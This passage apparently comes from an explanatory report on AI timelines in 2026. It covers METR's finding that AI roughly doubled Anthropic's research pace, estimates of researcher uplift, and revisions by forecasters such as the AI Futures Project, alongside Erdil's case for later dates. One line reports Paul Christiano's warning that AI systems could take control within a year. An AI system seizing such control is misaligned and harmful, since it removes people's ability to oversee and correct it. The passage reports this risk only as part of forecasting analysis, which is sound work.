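Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does the calculation in reverse, starting from the Anthropic assessment's finding that capabilities are improving twice as fast and working out how much AI must be helping researchers if AI is the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Capabilities improve through better software and more training compute. If only software progress has accelerated, its speed must have more than doubled for the overall rate of progress to double. For example, if software normally supplies half of the progress, it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra settles on a required software speedup of two to three times.

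Better software, in turn, needs both researchers and compute for experiments. If they matter equally and compute has had no extra boost, the uplift must be the square of the software speed-up, or between four and nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about ten.

A tenfold uplift is more than the help of nine extra colleagues, because it is equivalent to a person doing everything ten times as fast. Greenblatt had defined uplift this way in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If the uplift were fourfold, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them and have its technical staff do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic's models at the time were that useful.

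Cotra's figure also depends on the dispute about research compute. If Anthropic expanded its experiments in step with its researchers' output, as Tadepalli supposes, a two- to threefold software speed-up would need only a two- to threefold uplift, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That uplift is close to Kwa's estimate from code, though his data are several months older. A doubling of progress at Anthropic could therefore reflect an uplift of about threefold or about tenfold, depending largely on a compute figure that the company has not published.

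### What people think AI does for them

Anthropic's staff gave an even higher estimate than Cotra's. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October 2026, where they voted with emoji reactions, they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its own earlier work gives good reason for caution.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with open-source developers. It randomly allowed AI for some of their tasks and forbade it for others, so that the results did not depend on which tasks people chose to give to AI. AI made the developers about 20 percent slower on average, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

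The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers had little experience with AI and the tools were far weaker than those of late 2026. Kwa reports that by 2026 developers were so reluctant to work without AI that METR could not run such a trial to measure the effect. The trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR (2026) used a survey instead. The median estimates were that the value of respondents' work had changed by 1.4 to 2 times and its speed by 3 times. METR had expected the speed estimates to exceed the value estimates, since people can do a task much faster even if it wasn't worth much. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers almost the same period in which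 the trial had measured a slowdown, although the two groups and their work differed.

Company surveys have additional problems. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of its own staff as part of its evidence. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey gave little support for that conclusion, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Such surveys can overstate or understate AI's ability to automate research.

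Even a true twelvefold uplift would make research only four times as fast if compute stayed the same, according to Greenblatt's formula. The effect on capabilities would be smaller still, because capabilities also depend on training compute.

### Which parts of research can AI do?

Anthropic also tracks the share of research work its models do with only high-level supervision. By its count, that share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This measure is more relevant to full automation than lines of code, because it reflects how much people still have to direct the work. But what counts as high-level supervision is a matter of judgment, and progress on the easiest quarter of the work may not predict progress on the rest. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers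 described "signs of life".

Choosing experiments is one of the harder parts of AI research, and it is especially important because compute is limited. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always carried them out, so better programming could not explain better results. The human baseline was the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

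The result weakens the argument that automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Getting 2.3 times as much from each chip is equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, which would make research about 45 percent faster under Greenblatt's formula. This estimate assumes that the advantage carries over from eight test tasks to a company's real research, and that the company's own staff are no better at choosing experiments than the recruited experts. Neither is certain, and such comparisons are only possible on tasks whose results someone can score.

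AI did much worse when METR tested judgment more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models on 20 November, adding open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original time-horizon test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

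The difference from *TasteVal* may come from how much of the problem people had already defined. Choosing the next experiment is easier when the goal is fixed and each result shows whether the last choice was good. To design a useful evaluation, a model has to decide what is worth measuring, and it may have no quick way to tell whether it chose well. Such work also doesn't produce the checkable results that developers use to train models. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended ones.

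AI's weak judgment doesn't prevent it from speeding up research while people still choose the goals, which is mostly how METR describes the work at Anthropic. Weak judgment becomes a bigger obstacle as AI takes over the rest of the work.

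## What dates do forecasters give, and how have they moved?

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and within two weeks several prominent forecasters responded by moving their dates earlier. One group, the AI Futures Project, had already moved its dates three times in the previous year, once later and twice earlier.

Many of these forecasts are medians, meaning the date by which the forecaster thinks a milestone has a 50 percent chance of having arrived. The median is usually later than the most likely year, because a milestone could be decades away but can't come before today. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 a 15 percent chance and 2029 a 10 percent chance, and spread the rest over many later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is after 2029.

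### *AI 2027* and the move to later dates

The best-known date comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The authors considered 2027 only the single most likely year, and they added a note in November 2025 to clarify this, because the title is easy to mistake for the date they expected.

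According to *Introducing AI 2027*, which accompanied the scenario, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The team suggested in the announcement that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly.

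In December 2025, the group replaced the model behind the scenario. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model did. The delay came more from a change in method than from new evidence. The group now expected AI to speed up research much less before it could do all of the coding.

The group also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65 percent figure is an average over categories, and averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real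 software problems, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85 percent.

The scenario's takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75 percent.

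### Earlier again in April and August 2026

The group's dates had begun to move back by then. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians. The first row uses somewhat different milestones, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
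| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April move mostly to faster progress in coding. The group had assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After seeing data on new models, Kokotajlo changed this to four months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo's change shortens the time needed for six doublings from 33 months to 24.

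Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had required it to succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. With task length doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers. The other uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors guess how much a company would earn when it had an Automated Coder, and extend the trend to that point. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit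 margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly tried not to look at the results before choosing.

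Lifland and his co-author Brendan Halstead still reached different dates from the same model. Lifland's forecast was later than the model's, partly to allow for unnoticed mistakes and a possible shortage of data. He had made a similar adjustment for *AI 2027*, whose model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder while his own median was 2030, and he thinks the later date now looks better. Halstead, whose median for an Automated Coder was January 2029, thought the model was overconfident. It gave a 70 percent chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030, which he lowered to 60 percent.

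Since the August update, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for instance, a government slowing it down. Someone who expects a slowdown could agree with every technical assumption and still expect the milestones later.

### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again. All of them now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the research milestone soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. For both milestones to arrive by the end of 2027, AI would have to go from taking over AI research to matching top experts at nearly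 everything within a few months.

METR's estimate was the biggest single reason for the change. METR credited AI with 80 percent of an overall doubling, which corresponds to the group's speed-up of roughly 1.7-fold (2^0.8). If the overall acceleration were 1.3-fold or 3-fold, neither of which would have surprised METR, the same calculation would give a speed-up of about 1.2 or 2.4. A speed-up of 1.2 is no higher than the one the group considers for May 2026, so it would mean that AI's contribution had not grown in the six months since.

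Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
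| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. But people may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the date based on staff estimates too early. The fourth method gives July if AI provided no meaningful speed-up a year ago, and December if staff are right about how that speed-up has grown. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that a software-driven explosion happens.

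The earliest date comes from the group's full model. The group runs it with many combinations of assumptions and keeps the runs in which AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Half of those runs reach the milestone by February 2027. Requiring the runs to also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May moves the date later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs than in most of the runs that match only the November figure.

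Those runs are hard to rely on because the August version of the model had given the 1.7-fold speed-up less than a 4 percent chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive. Either something unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. The group looked mainly for faults in the model, but its analysis was preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. I give the February date little weight because it depends on unusual runs of a model that had just failed a test. METR's estimate could also be wrong, since Tadepalli credits AI with less of the acceleration and outsiders can't check the redacted evidence.

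The simpler methods avoid some of these problems, but several of them extend trends from the past year at Anthropic. If that year included a one-time jump from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suspects, those methods would give dates that are too early.

Even so, the update reversed one of the group's main reasons for expecting slower progress. In August, it had estimated that real-world progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and that AI's help to researchers lagged furthest behind. In November, it calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

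### Other forecasts since the METR assessment

Many who responded to METR moved their forecasts in the same direction, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes several of these responses and worries that some people are going too far, too fast. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI forward by about three years. The table gives forecasts from November 2026.

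| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Paul Christiano | Takeover by AI systems | Possible within 6 to 12 months |

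These positions are closer than they look from the dates alone. The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is above or below 50%. Assuming nobody slows development down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Patel's date is for a more demanding milestone and is compatible with AI taking over AI research a year or two earlier.

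Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave no median date but warned that very rapid progress could come soon enough for AI systems to take control within a year. He wants developers to pause until safety and security are much better. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year.

Many of these people were reacting to the same assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached a date independently. If METR overestimated the acceleration, these forecasts could all be too early. Mowshowitz complains that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. In his view, the assessment mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress.

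### Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

Large surveys have given much later dates. AI Impacts, a research group, has regularly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when various milestones will arrive. In its 2023 survey, the combined answers gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

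The 2047 date doesn't directly contradict a forecast of automated AI research in 2027, because outperforming people at every task is much harder than automating AI research. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers asked when every occupation, rather than every task, could be automated gave an even chance by 2116. A job is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view of the whole process.

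Turning the answers into one date adds further uncertainty. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. Suppose three respondents have medians of 2028, 2035 and 2090. Taking the middle one gives 2035, while averaging all three gives 2051.

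The next survey was AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to its subtitle, researchers expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought", but they answered in 2024, before most of the progress that led other forecasters to change their dates in 2026. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That was far too late, since AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

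Repeated surveys of the same panel are better for tracking changes in opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. In early results, the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how quickly. The institute later revised its report because of an error involving the framing of a survey question.

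### Dates that lapsed and dates that came early

In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

More recent dates have lapsed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Only one came true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were:

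- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The site counts only one prediction in five as a success, but it picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are not a fair sample of forecasts. It also counts a prediction that comes true a little late as a miss. Amodei's date passed, for example, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies.

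Todd finds the opposite error in a broader set of forecasts covering 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, a milestone that a company leader expects in two years would take two to six years.

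Some forecasts were much too low. Todd, who was more optimistic than most members of the LEAP panel, expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario gave its largest AI company revenue of only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

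*I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses a forecast from early 2026 that looked too low within a month. At the time, the best model METR had measured could do five-hour software tasks about half the time. The trend since 2019 implied that this time horizon would be somewhat below 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecast was 24 hours, to allow for a faster recent trend.

Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. That is sensible when the evidence is thin, but the faster trend continued.

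A detailed model can also fail because of one bad input. Cotra and Davidson each based forecasts on how quickly AI developers would gain effective compute. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective that found them nearly right about spending and the price of computing. But Cotra had assumed, largely from one paper, that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient with annual growth of 30 percent and 243 times as efficient with annual growth of 200 percent.

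Several of the predictions that lapsed were that AI would replace people in a job or surpass them at everything, while those that came true early were about test scores, mathematics problems and company revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to replace people, in this case a whole team, including at work that is hard to score. AI's record of reaching benchmarks earlier than forecast is therefore weaker evidence that this milestone will come early than that the next benchmark will.

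### How much weight a median can bear

Lifland's median for coding automation moved from 2030 to early 2032 and back to January 2030 in 16 months. In April 2025 the group considered 2027 the most likely year. It then moved away from that date, but now again expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. Each change had a stated reason, but one came from rebuilding a model, another partly from a new opinion of how good a coder must be, and the latest mainly from one company's results. Because a few months of news can move a median by a year or more, these forecasts are too unstable for a plan that depends on getting the year right.

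Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence appears, but frequent revisions in the same direction suggest that each one was too small. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier three times in 2026, which gives Mowshowitz's complaint some support. But the same reasoning, applied to the December 2025 revision, would have favored a later date.

The ranges are more informative than the medians. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Halstead's corresponding dates were January 2027 and January 2050, and Kokotajlo's were January 2027 and April 2030. The early dates fall within five months of each other, while the late dates span about 40 years. A government deciding whether to be ready in 2027 could have acted on the early dates before METR published anything,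 without choosing between the three medians.

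## Why do informed people disagree about the dates?

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. The two have been comparing forecasts since 2023, so each probably knows the other's main arguments. In November 2026 they met again on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the host, Patel (2026), writes that he had expected a debate but that they agreed on much more than he thought they would.

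### How far apart are they?

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2040 comes from the forecasts using different milestones, so someone could accept both dates without contradiction. Kokotajlo's date is for automating one job, AI research. Erdil's is probably for automating all the work that people can do remotely, including that of accountants and lawyers as well as AI researchers, since he used that milestone in earlier forecasts.

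The rest is a disagreement about the world. According to Patel, it mainly concerns the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts this above 50 percent and Erdil at around 20. (In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10 to 20 percent over the next three years.)

That difference is enough to explain most of the gap in the dates. If such an explosion would bring full automation, Erdil's 50 percent chance of full automation by 2040 consists of 20 points from an early explosion and 30 from everything that might happen later. Raising the 20 to 50 would move his median from 2040 to the end of 2028, even if he changed nothing else. Medians make this kind of disagreement look bigger than it is. Both men consider the difference in their probabilities fairly small, and they agree that the world needs a plan in either case.

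They also disagreed when forecasting the same thing. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023), in *AI Timelines*, each estimated when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later and then back again. Erdil's median has moved about two decades earlier, if "full automation" means roughly the same thing as doing 99 percent of those jobs.

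Erdil identifies the software-driven explosion as his main disagreement with Kokotajlo. He doubts that AI systems could fit ten years of progress into about six months with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks progress would probably accelerate a lot once AI did all the research, though he admits some uncertainty. Their disagreement depends largely on the returns to research effort and on how much compute limits those returns, and nobody has measured either well.

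Erdil has moved towards Kokotajlo on this question too. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave about a 10 percent chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months, while the world's stock of compute no more than doubled. His latest estimate is at least as high and covers only three years.

### The last few percent

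Forecasts of when AI will automate work depend heavily on how much of the work it has to do. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected a drop-in replacement for a remote worker in about 2045, by which he meant one that could do "literally everything". Tamay Besiroglu, the other guest, said his answer depended on whether the worker had to do everything or only most things. For everything, he would take about five years, or 20 percent, off Erdil's forecast.

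Suppose AI takes over half of the remaining tasks every two years. It can do 90 percent of them after less than seven years, 99 percent after about 13, and 99.9 percent after 20. Two forecasters who agreed completely about this process could still give dates more than a decade apart if one was predicting when AI could do "nearly all" tasks and the other when it could do "all" of them. A forecast of when AI could do a job will also be earlier than a forecast of when employers will have handed it over.

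### Which trend to extend

Many arguments for early dates start from the speed of recent progress and the short distance that seems to remain. Erdil objects that this reasoning works only if people know which trend to extend, and that no benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work. The table shows how much the choice of trend matters. The coding figure comes from the August update by Lifland and colleagues, the Anthropic figure from Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, and the others from Erdil.

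| Trend | How it continues | What it reaches | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help that AI gives to coders | Gain doubles every five months | Automated Coder | May 2028 |
| Anthropic's revenue | At its early-2026 pace | The whole world's current GDP | Early 2028 |
| NVIDIA's revenue | At a steady percentage rate | The cost of all remote work | 2032 or 2033 |
| NVIDIA's revenue | By the same dollar amount each quarter | The cost of all remote work | After centuries |
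| Workers' share of US income | At its past pace | Automation of remote work | After a century or more |

Each of these rows extends real data, though nobody believes all of them. Wiblin mentions the Anthropic extrapolation to show how extreme the company's growth was, and Erdil considers the linear extrapolation of NVIDIA's growth clearly too pessimistic. People who expect an early explosion mostly follow measures of what AI can do on a computer, while those who expect a late one give more weight to its effect on the economy so far.

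#### A small number with a large effect

Even people who extend the same trend can get very different dates. The coding forecast in the table uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so Lifland and colleagues track uplift minus 1, the gain itself, and assume that it grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

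In August, Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, with the gain (uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as something like a lower bound on current uplift. That figure is the bottom of a range from a February 2026 METR study. METR thought the range was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 is a gain of 0.04, which has to double about 4.6 times to reach Kokotajlo's starting point. If each doubling takes six months, the Automated Coder arrives about 28 months later than it would from that starting point. The next table uses the same illustrative six months.

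| Current uplift | Doublings needed to reach 20 | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 53 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 39 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 16 |

The top of METR's range was 1.2. An engineer might hardly notice the difference between 1.04 and 1.2, but it moves the forecast by 14 months. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds only about four months.

Surveys of engineers measure the speed of growth better than the starting point. Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-term trend. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. But if the true gain is only a third of what they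 report, the starting point is off by 1.6 doublings, or nine to ten months if each doubling takes six months.

An uplift of 1.04 is no longer plausible for Anthropic if METR's November assessment is even roughly right. But a plausible range of 2 to 4 would still leave a gap of more than nine months between the estimated dates, even if everyone agreed on the doubling time.

METR's time horizon has a similar problem with its baseline. The people who set the human times have never seen the software before. Wiblin suggests that someone who worked with it every day might sometimes need as little as a tenth of the time. Measured against that person, a 20-hour horizon would be only two hours, and if the horizon doubled every four months, AI would take another 13 months to get back to 20 hours.

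### The case for multi-decade timelines

Erdil's 2025 essay is the most detailed argument for late dates. His median estimate for automating all remote work was about 20 years away, with around a 30 percent chance of it happening within ten. He found it quite plausible that AI would eventually cause explosive growth in the whole economy. But he expected the acceleration to begin only after AI had automated much of the economy, because it would require more chips and data as well as more research.

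He starts from NVIDIA, which supplies AI chips to the whole industry and publishes its revenue every quarter. He uses what people now earn from remote work to estimate how large that revenue would be if AI did all of it. Jobs that Americans could do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the global figure would be around $30 trillion, which he lowers to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its average percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

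Erdil doesn't expect that to happen, because very fast growth usually slows as an industry gets bigger. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. In the quarter century since, it has doubled at most twice after inflation. In his central forecast for AI, the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling.

A slowdown of this kind has a large effect. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year.

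| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (the same dollar amount every year) | 127 years |

Erdil says the exact figure of 30 percent doesn't matter, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. That claim is too strong, because in this example the growth rate has to fall by about 25 percent with each doubling before the total time reaches two decades. A 10 percent fall adds only three years.

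The slowdown had not started by early 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. He attributes some of this to Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, making up more of the total, and says Anthropic's growth might fall towards OpenAI's three- or fourfold a year.

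A year or so of rapid growth doesn't refute Erdil, however. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion of annualised revenue by July 2026. If AI companies need $20 trillion a year and triple their revenue annually, they will get there in 2031. If they start at the same pace but their growth rate falls by 30 percent with each doubling of revenue, they will get there in about 2047. Both forecasts fit the same data, and the 16-year gap comes entirely from whether growth is assumed to slow.

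Past industries give good reason to expect AI's trends to slow somewhat. But their products could not do the research that improved them, and Kokotajlo expects AI to do that. He would say that the internet is the wrong comparison, while Erdil would say that anyone who expects AI to be an exception bears the burden of proof. Todd wrote in 2026 that if the trends merely continued, something like artificial general intelligence and an intelligence explosion would probably arrive in three to four years, and that an acceleration could bring them in one or two. Together with Erdil's slowdown, these make three sets of dates based on broadly the same history.

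#### Chips and brains

Erdil's other main argument, about compute, is that AI should lose much of its advantage in speed and cost as it moves into tasks that suit human brains. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but in 2025 they were less than ten times faster at tasks such as searching the web and writing a report. He attributes this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people do effortlessly are much harder for computers than tasks people find difficult. Evolution has had a long time to make human brains efficient at some tasks but hardly any time to do so for arithmetic.

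He therefore expects that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 equalled only about four million people. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years total AI compute will be about ten times that of all human brains.

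This kind of argument is old, and it can give an early or a late date. An essay by Epoch AI describes how, in 1999, Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second, extended Moore's Law and predicted human-level AI for 2029. His estimate of the brain's computing power was ten times Erdil's, but his date was much earlier because he was asking when computers would match one person, while Erdil is asking when they could do the work of everyone.

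For an explosion in AI research, the relevant number is much closer to Kurzweil's, because leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, not billions. Even four million brain-equivalents would be a huge research workforce, so a shortage of compute for running AI workers could delay the automation of all remote work by many years without delaying the automation of AI research. Erdil replies that research is not much easier to automate than other remote work, since a real job involves a lot of messy detail besides writing code and interpreting results. He separately argues that experiments need their own compute.

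Erdil supports his compute argument by pointing out that in early 2025, AI brought in only about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to an H100, a common NVIDIA model from 2022. That is close to average world output per person, and it had not risen since ChatGPT came out, although the models had become far more capable. If AI workers were about to become enormously productive, one might expect revenue per chip to be higher.

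Wiblin reports that the price of renting an H100 rose by 50 percent between December 2025 and July 2026, although the cost of a given amount of compute had fallen by about 30 percent a year over the previous decade. He attributes the rise to AI agents, which became much more useful at about the time it began. The rise is still small compared with what full automation would imply. Todd suggests that if AI could do everything a remote worker does, an H100 might eventually cost about as much per hour as an American office worker, or $50 instead of around $2.

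Erdil called his own arguments against a software-driven explosion "not very strong". He thought an explosion was about as likely as not if they failed, so his overall estimate of 10 percent implies that he gave them only about a one in five chance of failing. A reader who found them half as convincing would get a much higher number. His case for a slowdown in revenue is stronger because it has historical examples behind it, but it is about the automation of the whole economy and doesn't rule out an explosion that starts in one company's laboratory.

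### Will the missing abilities arrive?

People who agree about the trends may still disagree about whether today's AI lacks something important. In autumn 2025, many in the industry thought it did. Wiblin recalls a common view that AI could not do significant jobs until it was a hundred times more reliable, could keep learning as it worked, or had some other major design improvement. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October and thought they would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he described them as a powerful alien tool that was transforming his profession.

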